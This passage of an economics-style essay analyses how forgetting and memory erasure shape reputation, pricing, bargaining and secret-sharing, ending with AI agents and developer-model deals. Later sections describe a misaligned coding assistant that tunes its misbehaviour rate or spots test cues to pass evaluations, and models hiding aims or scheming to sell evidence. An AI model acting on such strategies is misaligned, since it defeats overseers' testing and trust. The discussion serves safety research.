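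A seller will do honest work only if each new entry raises trust enough. For the earlier seller, with δ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, honest work costs 0.5 more than cheating and deleting. In return, it raises the probability of trust in every later round, and full trust is worth 2 per round. At δ = 0.9, a permanent gain that starts next round is worth nine times its per-round value, so each entry must raise the probability of trust by at least 0.5/(9 × 2), or about 2.8 percentage points. Such an increase can happen at most 36 times before the probability reaches 100%, so an ordinary seller eventually stops adding entries.

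Pei shows that in every equilibrium, reputation and trust rise with the length of the clean record, while an ordinary seller becomes less likely to do honest work and more eager to delete the record of its cheating. The seller gains less from one more good entry and has more to lose from a bad one. Once its record reaches the maximum length for an ordinary seller, it cheats and deletes in every round. In the example, this earns it at least 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for dealing honestly with trusting customers. Only honest sellers have longer records, so customers who see one are right to trust the seller completely.

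As evidence for this pattern, Pei cites research on eBay, where sales rise with the number of good reviews. One study of the site found that 99.3% of reviews were positive, although many buyers were dissatisfied. These figures could have other explanations, since a buyer may stay silent even if the seller applies no pressure.

The process can be worth little even if it ends in high trust. If sellers stay in business for a long time, customers expect honest ones to have long records, so a short clean record looks suspicious. Suppose nine sellers in ten are honest, the rest are ordinary, and sellers last 10,000 rounds on average. An honest seller spends about 0.4% of that time with fewer than 36 entries on its record. If all the ordinary sellers kept clean records that short, a customer who saw one would have only about a 3% chance of dealing with an honest seller.

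Trust would then grow too slowly to reward honest work. In equilibrium, some ordinary sellers cheat at the start and leave the bad entry in place, which permanently ends their reputation. The sellers who still have clean records are then more likely to be honest, so trust can grow fast enough to reward honest work. But sellers will give up a reputation only if it is worth little, so in the example customers trust a new seller at most 28% of the time. Pei's upper bound on a long-lived seller's average payoff is (1 − δ)c/δ, or about 0.06 per round here. The bound holds even if only a small share of sellers are ordinary, and an honest seller with the same costs does no better.

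Honest sellers could try to fix this by showing only part of their records, so that a short one no longer looked suspicious, but Pei proves that no rule for doing so can bring a long-lived seller significantly more than its highest equilibrium payoff when nobody shows anything. That payoff is close to 0 if honest sellers are too rare for customers to trust a seller they know nothing about.

The length of a record stops being informative if a seller can rewrite entries as well as delete them. An ordinary seller who could cheaply turn a bad entry into a good one would never do honest work, because it could get the same record by cheating and then rewriting the entry. The price of a deletion also matters, and a record keeper who sells deletions can set it.

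### Reputations for carrying out threats

A reputation can also frighten people, whether the threat is holding out for a better price or something worse. In an example from Schlegel and Sun, a criminal gang extorts a different business every day. The owner offers a high or a low payment, and the gang either takes it or kills the owner. Later owners learn what happened from newspapers and gossip, and they suspect that the gang may be reckless, meaning it kills anyone who makes a low offer.

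Suppose the high payment is 3, the low payment is 1 and an attack costs the owner 21. If only a reckless gang would attack, an owner who gives probability p to recklessness expects a low offer to cost

21p + (1 − p) = 1 + 20p.

This exceeds 3 when p is above 0.1. An owner who puts the chance of recklessness at 2% would therefore offer 1, at an expected cost of 1.4.

An ordinary gang also has a reason to attack. If it ever takes 1, everyone learns that it isn't reckless, and it gets only 1 from every later victim. If it attacks instead, it loses 1 today but keeps getting 3 from later victims. Ignoring any other losses from violence, attacking is at least as good as taking 1 when 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. Owners who understand this expect an attack from either type, so they all pay 3, and the gang never has to attack anyone.

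If one owner takes a pill and forgets everything the gang has done, the gang still attacks him for offering 1, because it cares about what tomorrow's victims will read. Schlegel and Sun conclude that forgetting doesn't help an owner who does it alone. It could even kill him, if he mistakes the 2% chance of recklessness for the whole risk of attack. Erasing the gang's memory wouldn't help him either, because a gang can attack everyone who makes a low offer without remembering any earlier victim.

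Schlegel and Sun then have the owners invite the gang to a meeting and all take the pill in front of it. In the new equilibrium, the owners make low offers and an ordinary gang accepts them, because no owner's offer can depend on what the gang did before. The gang has to see the owners take the pill, because if it didn't know about the erasure, it would still attack to protect a reputation that no longer existed.

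With the numbers above, the plan also requires the owners' original suspicion to be low, because forgetting returns p to its starting value rather than to zero. If p starts at 2%, low offers make sense, but if it starts at 20%, an owner would expect to lose 5 by offering 1 and would still pay 3.

To end the extortion, the owners must also keep forgetting what the gang does, or cut off the news that reaches later victims. Suppose the pill removes only memories from before the meeting, and the newspapers keep publishing. The gang then loses its reputation but can rebuild it. If δ is at least 1/3, it will still attack the first owner who offers 1, because later owners will read about the attack and pay 3.

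A wipe can also help the gang. If the gang has accepted a low offer, the owners know it is ordinary and pay 1 from then on. Erasing that knowledge would restore the 2% suspicion, which the gang could use to collect 3 again.

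## Decide whether a bargainer gains by forgetting

The business owners who took the pill in front of the gang gained by forgetting, but only because the gang then behaved differently. A lone player with a good plan can ignore a memory it doesn't want, so forgetting helps only if it changes what somebody else does. We can decide whether a bargainer gains by comparing what the other party does when it expects the bargainer to remember with what it does when it expects the bargainer to forget.

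### A seller who forgets its customers

Schlegel and Sun credit the following example to the computer engineer Wei Dai. The same customer visits a shop on two days and wants at most one unit of a good each day. The good costs the shop nothing and doesn't keep overnight. The customer values a unit equally on both days, and the shop knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Neither side discounts the second day.

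Suppose first that the shop remembers. It charges a price p on day one, and customers buy if their value is at least some cutoff c. On day two, the shop knows whether a customer's value is at least c. It charges c to a customer who bought (if c is at least 1/2) and c/2 to one who refused, because c/2 is the best price when values are spread evenly from 0 to c. A customer whose value is exactly c gains c − p by buying on day one and nothing more on day two. If they refuse on day one, they gain c/2 by buying on day two. The two gains are equal when c = 2p.

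Customers with values above 2p therefore pay p and then 2p, while those between p and 2p refuse on day one and pay p on day two. The shop earns

3p(1 − 2p) + p² = 3p − 5p²,

which is highest at p = 0.3. It charges 0.3 on day one, then 0.6 to a customer who bought and 0.3 to one who refused. Four customers in ten pay 0.9 in total and three in ten pay 0.3, so it earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. (Schlegel and Sun's printed sum swaps the two weights, which would give 0.39, but their total is correct.)

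If the shop forgets the customer overnight and the customer knows it, buying today cannot raise tomorrow's price, so the customer buys whenever the price is below their value. By charging p on both days, the shop earns 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where the shop earns 0.5, more than it earns by remembering the customer.

Fudenberg and Villas-Boas (2005), in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*, explain why remembering loses the shop money. It earns what it would by charging everyone 0.6 on one day and 0.3 on the other, or 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.45. Both prices earn less than the best one-day price of 0.5, which brings in 0.25 a day. They show that the seller loses in this way for many other distributions of values, provided it is as patient as its customers.

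The shop could also earn 0.5 by promising in advance to charge 0.5 on both days, so forgetting is a substitute for commitment. A seller who can make that promise gains nothing from remembering purchases. Acquisti and Varian (2001) prove this in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* for customers with only two possible values. Suppose a share s of customers value each unit at H and the rest value it at L. Charging H on both visits earns 2sH, and charging L on both earns 2L. The best scheme that uses purchase history earns sH + L, which is the average of those two amounts and so cannot exceed the larger one.

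### Who has to know, and who loses

As with Bobble the investment bot, the result depends on what the other side believes. The table gives the most the shop can earn in each case. In the last row, the shop charges 0.5 on day one to look forgetful.

| Shop's memory | What the customer believes | Price on day one | Prices on day two | Shop earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.3 | 0.6 or 0.3 | 0.45 |
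| Erased | Erased | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Erased | Intact | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Intact | Erased | 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.25 | 0.5625 |

Forgetting in secret is the worst option for the shop, because customers still hide their interest and the shop learns nothing from those who don't. Its best option is to pretend to forget, so customers have good reason to doubt a shop that says it forgets.

The shop must also commit to forgetting before the customer chooses. If it can wait until the second morning to decide whether to take the pill, it will skip it after a refusal, because remembering the refusal lets it sell at 0.25 to some customers who would not pay 0.5.

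When the shop forgets, customers as a group lose 0.075 on average, more than the 0.05 the shop gains. Every customer with a value above 0.3 prefers the shop that remembers. For example, a customer with a value of 0.8 pays 0.9 for two units if the shop remembers and 1 if it forgets. One with a value of 0.4 buys a unit for 0.3 if the shop remembers and buys nothing if it forgets. *The Curse of Knowledge* (Laussel, Long and Resende, 2019) accordingly suggests that laws limiting what firms may record about customers could benefit a monopolist.

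### Longer relationships and exceptions

Remembering can cost a seller more when customers keep coming back. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas describe a result by Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole in which half the customers value each unit at 3 and half at 1. A customer who pays more than 1 reveals the higher value and gains nothing in any later round. By refusing once, that customer can pass for a low-value one and gain 2 in every later round. If δ is above 1/2, those later gains are worth more than a gain of 2 today. In a long relationship, a seller who remembers therefore ends up charging 1 and earning 1 per customer each round, while one who forgets can charge 3 and earn an average of 1.5.

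In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014), a seller who can commit to all its future prices earns n times the best one-day revenue over n days. A seller can match this benchmark if its customers can see that it forgets them every night.

In Laussel and colleagues' model, the firm groups customers by when they first bought and keeps cutting its introductory price to attract new ones. The more often it can change its prices, the longer customers wait, and its profit falls towards zero as the time between changes shrinks. In a later version, they limit this result to such coarse information and find a very different outcome if the firm learns exactly what each past customer would pay.

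A seller gains by remembering purchases if enough customers fail to look ahead. In Acquisti and Varian's model, when half of the customers value a unit at 2 and half at 1, the seller profits from purchase histories only if more than two-thirds of customers fail to look ahead.

A seller can also gain by using what it remembers to improve its service. Suppose 40% of customers value a first purchase at 2 and a second, personalised one at 3, while the rest value each at 1. Without using purchase histories, the seller earns at most 2 per customer on average. If it uses them, it can earn 2.2 by charging everyone 1 on the first visit and 3 on the second, when only the 40% buy.

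Two other exceptions arise when the basic assumptions change. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination by a Patient Seller* finds that a seller who is more patient than the buyer, and can commit to prices, does best by raising the price after a purchase. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Behavior-Based Pricing and Signaling of Product Quality*, find that when customers are unsure of a product's quality, using purchase histories can make it cheaper for a seller to show that its product is good, even if the seller can't commit to prices.

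### Two stubborn bargainers and a carpet

The shop gains because forgetting makes its customers less cautious. Schlegel and Sun argue that forgetting can also make a bargainer tougher. Their example uses a model from Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), in which each side may be a stubborn type that never changes its demand.

A buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a carpet that is worth $2,000 to the vendor, so a sale creates a surplus of $10,000. The vendor asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. They then wait until one of them gives in.

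| Who gives in | Buyer's gain | Vendor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor accepts $4,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Buyer pays $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

An ordinary bargainer would rather give in than wait forever, but would prefer the other to give in first. Each therefore imitates the stubborn type for a random length of time. For both to be willing to do this, waiting a moment longer must be worth exactly as much as giving in now. Let r be the discount rate, meaning the rate at which a delayed gain loses value, and let λ be the rate at which the other side gives in. Over a short time t, waiting brings an extra $6,000 with probability λt and costs 2,000rt by delaying a sure $2,000. These balance when

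λ = r × 2,000/6,000 = r/3.

Schlegel and Sun write the rate as β/3. They call β a discount factor, but the formula requires a discount rate.

The longer one side holds out, the more the other suspects that it is stubborn. If each side starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the other is stubborn, it becomes certain after a time of 3 × ln(100)/r, or about 14/r, because any ordinary bargainer would have given in by then. With r = 0.3 per hour, each side gives in at a rate of about 10% per hour, and the standoff can last up to 46 hours.

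Giving in at once is among the best choices for both sides, and it yields $2,000. Every other choice they make in equilibrium must be worth the same, so each ordinary party expects only $2,000 of the $10,000 surplus. Delay uses up the remaining $6,000. A higher r doesn't change this, because impatient bargainers give in sooner by just enough to offset their impatience.

The size of the loss depends on the extreme opening demands. Abreu and Gul also let the parties choose among many demands that a stubborn type might make. In that case, as the chance of stubbornness falls towards zero, equally patient parties each get about half the surplus and the delay disappears, so there is less waste for forgetting to remove.

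### Does the buyer win by forgetting?

Schlegel and Sun now let the buyer take the pill in front of the vendor after the opening offers. The buyer still knows the rules but can no longer tell how long the standoff has lasted. In their equilibrium, the buyer takes the pill and never offers more than $4,000, and an ordinary vendor gives in. They also assume that if a buyer refused the pill, the vendor would conclude that the buyer was a stubborn type and give in as well.

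This doesn't quite work, because a buyer who never gives in gets nothing from a stubborn vendor. A buyer with a small chance of giving in at each moment would eventually get $2,000 from a stubborn vendor and lose almost nothing with ordinary ones, who give in immediately. The buyer would do even better without the pill, because ordinary vendors would still give in and the buyer would remember enough to recognise a stubborn one and pay the $10,000.

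A modified version of the claim holds. Suppose the 1% suspicion still applies and the forgetful buyer gives in at the constant rate r/3. An ordinary vendor then expects $2,000 whether it waits or gives in. If about 98.7% of ordinary vendors give in at once and the rest give in later at rate 2r, the buyer cannot gain by choosing a different constant rate. The buyer expects about $7,890, compared with $2,000 without the pill. Fewer than one in a hundred ordinary buyers skip the pill, just enough to keep vendors unsure whether a buyer who skips it is stubborn.

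But in another equilibrium, the pill achieves nothing. A stubborn buyer has no use for it, so taking it shows the vendor that the buyer is ordinary. The vendor holds out, and the buyer gives in at once for $2,000. Without a pill, this has to happen. Abreu and Gul show that when offers are frequent, a bargainer known to be ordinary gives in almost immediately to one who may be stubborn. Forgetting stops the buyer from growing steadily more convinced that the vendor is stubborn, which makes a better result possible but doesn't guarantee it.

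If both sides take the pill, neither has an advantage. If they keep to their opening demands, the buyer may give in at once, the vendor may give in at once, or each may give in at the rate r/3 and expect $2,000, as before. In the last case, forgetting removes their reputations but doesn't end the standoff.

The two bargainers could do better by treating the two pills as proof that neither is stubborn and starting again with new offers. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, if two bargainers are equally patient and can make offers in quick succession, they agree at once on a nearly even split, which here is about $5,000 each. Neither needs to remember earlier offers to follow the strategies that lead to this split. The gain comes from learning that the other isn't stubborn, and any other public proof of that would work as well.

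Each side therefore wants to be the only one to forget, if the other will respond by giving in. A vendor who takes the pill before the market opens could gain the same advantage as the buyer. A vendor who expects to lose the standoff also has a reason not to watch the buyer take it, since the pill puts pressure on the vendor only if the vendor knows about it. Even without pills, Abreu and Gul find that when each side has several possible demands, the outcome can depend on who states one first.

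Forgetting can also stop a rival from signaling its plans through its actions. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a rival pays to enter a market, which is worthwhile only if it wins the main segment. The established firm sees the entry, infers that the rival is going for the main segment, and retreats to a niche. Now suppose the established firm can forget whether its rival has just entered or was always there, and most rivals were always there. Entry then no longer signals the rival's plan, so the established firm may keep the main segment and the rival may stay out. The equilibrium in which the rival enters and wins still exists, so here too the pill makes a good result possible but doesn't guarantee it.

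### Selling a secret

Some trades can happen only if one side forgets. A buyer cannot judge a secret without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem in the market for information. It can prevent useful deals. One study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding found that many relationships never form because the entrepreneur may fear imitation.

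In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) model an inventor and an investor. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. The investor can take whatever the inventor reveals without paying for it, so the inventor reveals nothing and gets 40, and the investor gets 0.

Their solution is to have two AI agents negotiate inside a sealed computing environment.

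1. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the secret.
2. The inventor's agent shows the secret to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the system releases the secret to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the system deletes the whole session.

The investor's agent can now inspect everything, because it cannot take the secret away without a deal. A deal adds 60 to what the inventor could get alone. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split this gain evenly, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gains 30 by agreeing to forget. They prove that the inventor's agent will disclose everything and a sale will follow if the agents make no mistakes and the environment is secure enough.

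The seller may need to forget too. In Schlegel and Sun's version, an American agent offers a list of names to the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB pays through an intermediary, holds the agent while it checks the names, and gets its money back if it takes the pill to forget them. If it keeps the list, it can require the agent to take the pill, so that the agent can't sell the names to anyone else.

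They suggest a similar arrangement for two countries on the brink of war. Each would let the other's general inspect its weapons, and the generals would negotiate based on what they saw. Both would then forget it, so neither could use it to plan an attack.

A seller can use cryptography to prove a fact about a secret without revealing the secret, but Stephenson and colleagues point out that the buyer still has to know which facts to ask about. A buyer looking for a forklift might receive proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, and then discover that it is an elephant. Showing the buyer's agent the whole secret avoids this problem. But even if the agent's memory is then deleted, the buyer can learn something about the invention's value from the fact that there was no deal.

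The agents can also make mistakes. The investor's budget limits how much its agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects any payment below the agreed share. In one calculation, Stephenson and colleagues assume that the payment can miss its target by up to twice the inventor's share of the most valuable possible invention. Half of all deals then fail, but the investor still expects to gain if the inventor's share is below 6/11. Stephenson and colleagues take this as evidence that the system tolerates large errors. But with an even split of the gains, the inventor's share is below 6/11 only if the inventor could realise less than 1/11 of the invention's value alone. In the example above, where the inventor could realise 40%, errors of this size would leave the investor worse off than not taking part.

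### Making the promise to forget credible

People cannot prove that they have forgotten something. Nor can the operator of ordinary software prove that data is gone, because the operator could have copied it before deleting it. Schlegel and Sun propose using a trusted execution environment, the sealed area of a processor described earlier. The hardware keeps the computer's owner from reading or altering what happens inside, and it issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. A bargainer can read the program, confirm that it deletes the session, and check the attestation before handing anything over. Schlegel and Sun cite a test on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which this protection slowed language models by less than 7%.

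An attestation covers only the program inside the sealed area. It can show that a shop's pricing agent starts each day without a customer file, but not that the shop has no second file elsewhere. Customers can be sure that a seller has forgotten them only if they can verify every source of information that affects the price. An invention is easier to protect because it can enter the sealed area encrypted, and the investor never holds a readable copy outside that area.

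The operator might also rerun the program on the same secret, trying different questions each time. One-time programs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed in 2008, are meant to prevent this by running once and then destroying the secrets they contain. Schlegel and Sun note that practical versions still depend on trusted hardware.

The known weaknesses of this hardware include side-channel attacks, in which an attacker who cannot read the data directly infers it from traces such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory the program uses. A method called oblivious RAM hides the pattern of memory use but not the other traces.

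Stephenson and colleagues would therefore split a secret among several hardware providers, so that no single breach exposes it. They estimate how valuable a secret can be before the providers would profit by colluding to steal it. In their example, any three of five providers can reconstruct the secret, and each would lose $7.5 billion if caught. Each breach alone has a 0.5% chance of detection, but Stephenson and colleagues assume that conspiracies are easier to spot, which raises the chance for three providers to 4.4%. On these figures, the system can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. If conspiracies were no easier to spot, the limit would fall to about $340 million. An inventor with a more valuable secret would reveal only part of it.

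Even secure hardware doesn't help if the agent running on it doesn't trust it. A language model cannot detect where it is running, so it must rely on the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten models as inventors' agents, with ten inventions and 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the invention it revealed. None of the runs used real trusted hardware, so the models saw only claims and simulated checks.

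| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a sealed environment | 0.30 |
| It was in one, with no way to check | 0.45 |
| It was in one, and the check passed | 0.47 |
| It was supposedly in one, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check than when they had only the claim. A passed check had mixed effects, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.24 to 0.64 but leading GPT-4o to reveal much less than it had on the claim alone. On average, the agents revealed less than half of what Stephenson and colleagues' theory recommends when deletion is certain.

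Some of this caution may be an ordinary negotiating tactic, unrelated to security. An inventor can reduce the problem by checking the attestation before the negotiation and instructing the agent to disclose everything. This shifts the job of judging the hardware from the agent to the inventor.

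## Measure the advantage of a bargainer who can erase the other's memory

Someone who can reset an AI agent can make it an offer, see the answer, erase the exchange and try again. How much this helps them depends mostly on what the agent expects to happen after it refuses.

### Retries against an unsuspecting seller

Suppose a buyer values a good at 1. The seller's reserve price r, the least it would accept, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the seller knows it. If the buyer can make a single offer p, the seller accepts with probability p, so the buyer's expected gain is p(1 − p). The best offer is 1/2, which gives the buyer 1/4 on average and the seller 1/8.

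Now the buyer can erase each refused offer and try again without penalty. The seller thinks every offer is the only one it will get, so it accepts anything that covers its reserve price, r. The buyer starts near 0 and raises the offer in tiny steps until the seller accepts. It pays almost exactly r, so it expects to gain about 1/2, and the seller gains almost nothing. Retries make trade more efficient, because a single offer of 1/2 loses every seller with a higher reserve price, but the buyer takes all of that gain as well as the 1/8 the seller would have expected from the single offer.

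A few retries achieve most of this. With n offers, the buyer does best to space them evenly, which gives the buyer a payoff of n/(2(n + 1)). Nine offers give the buyer 0.45 and the seller 0.045. The search is much faster if the buyer can also erase an acceptance, because each trial can then halve the range where the reserve price might lie. Ten trials narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width.

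*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents run a simulated business for a year, has a similar structure. Each new negotiation with a supplier over a product starts afresh, but the supplier keeps the same reserve price and never sells below it. The lowest price so far is therefore an upper limit on the reserve price, and an agent that keeps its own price history can lower that limit over time. However, each retry uses up part of the agent's working day, and the suppliers can learn too.

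### A seller who expects another offer

If a seller with a reserve price of 0.2 still forgets every refused offer but knows that the buyer will come back with a better one, it has no reason to accept 0.2. It can copy the plan of a seller with a higher reserve price and wait.

This limits what the buyer can gain. Let q(r) be the probability that a seller with reserve price r ends up selling. If r falls slightly and the seller keeps the same plan, its expected gain rises by q(r) times the fall. Adding up these increases shows that sellers' expected gain is at least the average of r × q(r). A sale creates a total gain of 1 − r, so the buyer can expect at most the average of (1 − 2r) × q(r). This average is largest, at 1/4, when every seller with r below 1/2 sells and no others do. If the seller plans well and knows what the buyer is doing, the buyer therefore gains no more from any number of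 retries than from a single offer.

Retries can even make the buyer worse off. After a seller refuses 1/2, the buyer knows that the seller's reserve price r is probably higher and wants to offer more. A seller who foresees this refuses 1/2 even if r is low. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase described the same problem with the roles reversed, in which a monopolist's customers wait for it to cut its price.

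Suppose each further try shrinks both sides' gains by 1%. In one equilibrium, the seller accepts any offer of at least 0.9 + 0.1r. The seller needs no memory to follow this rule, because it depends only on the current offer. The buyer opens at about 0.91, raises its offer slowly and expects to gain only 0.045.

The seller does even better if it can fix its rule in advance and the buyer knows the rule. It can then refuse everything below 0.99, and the buyer's best reply is to offer 0.99 at once. If the buyer doesn't know the rule, retries help it find out. A buyer with only one offer might propose 1/2 and lose the deal. The table compares these cases, with the same 1% cost for each further try.

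| Case | Seller accepts | Buyer expects | Seller expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer | r or more | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Retries, but the seller thinks each offer is the only one | r or more | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Retries, and the seller expects them | 0.9 + 0.1r or more | 0.045 | 0.43 |
| Retries, and the seller has fixed its rule | 0.99 or more | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The buyer's advantage comes from the seller's mistaken belief that refusing an offer ends the bargaining. Erasure keeps the seller from discovering the mistake, because a seller who remembered refusing one offer would soon notice that others followed. The operator of a selling agent can correct the mistake without restoring the agent's memory, by telling the agent that buyers may retry or by giving it a minimum price. Once the seller expects retries, the buyer would do better to give up the power to erase and make one final offer, if it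 could prove that it had given up that power.

### Trials on a simulated copy

A bargainer who has another agent's code can run a copy of it before the real encounter. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of their payoff to learn what the other will do. The simulated player doesn't know whether this has happened, or cannot react to it.

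Their main example changes the payoffs in the story of Alice and the investment bot Bobble. Alice has $100,000. If she invests and Bobble cooperates, each gains $25,000, but Bobble can instead take the original sum and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without simulation, Alice doesn't invest. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the bot first, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. Bobble gets $25,000 if it cooperates. If it defects, it gets $150,000 only when Alice doesn't simulate, which happens one time in six, so it also averages $25,000. Alice's expected gain is $16,250, so both do better than they would without simulation.

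Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. Suppose Ana chooses a row in the following game and Ben chooses a column. Each cell gives Ana's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ben prefers Left whatever Ana does, so she plays Down and gets 2. If Ana always simulates Ben before choosing, he can play Right, knowing that she will see it and respond with Up, which gives him 2 and her 1. Kovařík and his co-authors prove that if somebody pays Ana to always simulate, Ben in effect moves first and commits to an action. The seller with a fixed minimum price gains for the same reason.

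Simulation harms both sides when a deal depends on keeping a secret. In another of their examples, two partners could each earn 100 from a joint business, after which the first protects its share with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison, so the second partner normally doesn't try to guess. If the second could easily simulate the first's choice of password, it would steal the money. The first foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both get nothing.

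These results assume that the simulated agent cannot tell a trial from the real encounter. If it could, the seller in the price example could refuse every offer below 0.9 in trials to make the buyer overestimate the seller's reserve price.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work out how much difference this makes. A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if it never wrote insecure code in a test. The assistant remembers nothing between tasks. Suppose it is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend, and that it gains 1 for each piece of insecure code in real use. If it cannot recognise a test, it must misbehave at the same rate p throughout, so it maximises

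(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

At the best rate, 1/1,001, the assistant has about a 37% chance of passing every test. If it passes, it then writes about ten insecure pieces of code. The tests often catch the assistant, and even when they don't, they limit how much insecure code it writes.

This changes if the assistant sometimes sees a clue about whether it is being tested. If real tasks often contain a clue that no test does, the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees that clue, and so pass every test no matter how many are added. If the tests are easier to recognise than the real tasks, an assistant that sees no clue infers that it is probably in real use and misbehaves. More testing can still catch it, because some tests contain no clue either.

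### When both sides watch the trial

Retries need not favour one side. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two agents who watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. In the trade game, one simulation doesn't stop them from cheating, because agents who have just watched it know that they are in the real encounter and that nothing follows it.

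Cooperation becomes possible if the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, whose agents watch another, and so on. With some probability, say 1%, the device refuses to run a further simulation, so the chain doesn't continue forever. An agent that has watched several honest rounds can't tell whether it is real or a simulation that another pair is watching. If it cheats and is real, it gets α. If it cheats and is simulated, the agents watching it will cheat in turn, and the real agents end up with 0.

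The three authors prove that this one-shot encounter is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The chance that the device runs another simulation takes the place of δ, so grim trigger works if that chance is at least (α − 1)/α. With α = 2, the device can fail to run another simulation up to half the time. The folk theorem also carries over, including its unequal bargains. For example, one agent could demand the right to cheat whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

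### Secrets revealed in an erased round

A buyer who repeats the negotiation learns the seller's reserve price, but before its memory is erased, the seller can also reveal other things, such as a rival's offer or an idea for a product. A minimum price doesn't protect this information, and the buyer can use it even if the two never agree on a deal.

The sealed environment that Stephenson and colleagues propose for selling inventions works because the investor's agent forgets after a failed negotiation. If only the inventor's agent forgets, the investor keeps the idea and the inventor doesn't know that anyone disclosed it. An agent in this position needs rules about what it may say as well as what it may accept.

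### Deals between AI developers and their models

AI developers can erase, copy and question their own models at will, which makes any bargain with a model one-sided. Some AI safety researchers nevertheless propose paying misaligned models to reveal their aims or stop sabotaging their work. They reason that a model too weak to seize power might prefer a modest payment to an attempt that would probably fail. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of powerful AI, warns that negotiating is riskier for the model. The developers may learn something private, while the model by default forgets the conversation.

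Retries increase the developer's advantage. Suppose a model would admit to hidden aims in response to one in every hundred wordings of an offer. If its answers are independent, a developer who tries 500 wordings, resetting the model's memory after each, has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one admission. One admission may be enough for the developer to retrain or withdraw every copy. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib makes the related objection that a model that exposes itself may lose its place in the future even if the deal goes roughly to plan.

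Alexa Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, suggests making the negotiation uninformative. Developers would tell every model, aligned or not, to negotiate as if it were misaligned and to say at the end that it is aligned, unless it is in fact misaligned and wants the deal. A model that turns the offer down would then reveal nothing. Another option is to give the model a scratchpad that it can verify is private, so that it can weigh an offer without giving itself away. Neither method would protect a model that accepts one wording in a hundred, because the 500 attempts would still produce an acceptance.

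That requires limits on the retries themselves. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden would accept many reworded offers if they help the model take true facts seriously, but not if they work by giving it false beliefs. Finnveden concedes that it may be hard to tell which is happening.

### Promises of compensation

Redwood Research proposes that developers promise to compensate models for the risk of negotiating. Finnveden would extend this to any model that harms its own interests by helping people, especially if somebody deceived it. The payments would depend on both the harm to the model and the benefit to the developer.

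In the price example, a buyer who retries ends up paying exactly the seller's reserve price, so the seller is exactly as well off as if it had kept the good. Promising that the seller will not regret the deal would therefore cost the buyer nothing. To restore even the 1/8 that the seller expects from a single offer, the buyer has to share its gain.

A model that has forgotten a negotiation also cannot claim what it is owed. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) therefore proposes that a company save the weights of every model it deploys, and the prompts and context of any experiment that deceived a model. The company could later restore the model to the state in which it made its decision, and pay it. But the draft states only an intention to compensate models if this doesn't significantly harm the company's other interests, and leaves the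 details open.

Models also have reason to doubt that an offer is real, since developers routinely test them with invented situations. Finnveden suggests a special string of text that developers would use only when telling the truth, and Forethought's draft turns this string into a pair of tags that only authorised staff could use. The company would log each use and publish a quarterly compliance report. A model would still have to believe that the policy exists, and the company also controls the model's training. Pan thinks current models have no source of information that is secure against their developers, but hopes that models doing advanced AI research could judge which evidence would be too hard to fake.

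One experiment suggests that offers can already change a model's behaviour, although payment may not be the reason. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of deceiving them, and offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they paid the money. But offering money made no more difference than offering a chance to raise the objection with Fish, who works on model welfare.

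Payment can also create bad incentives. As Transformer points out, a model that expects $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme in order to sell the evidence.

### Outside guarantors

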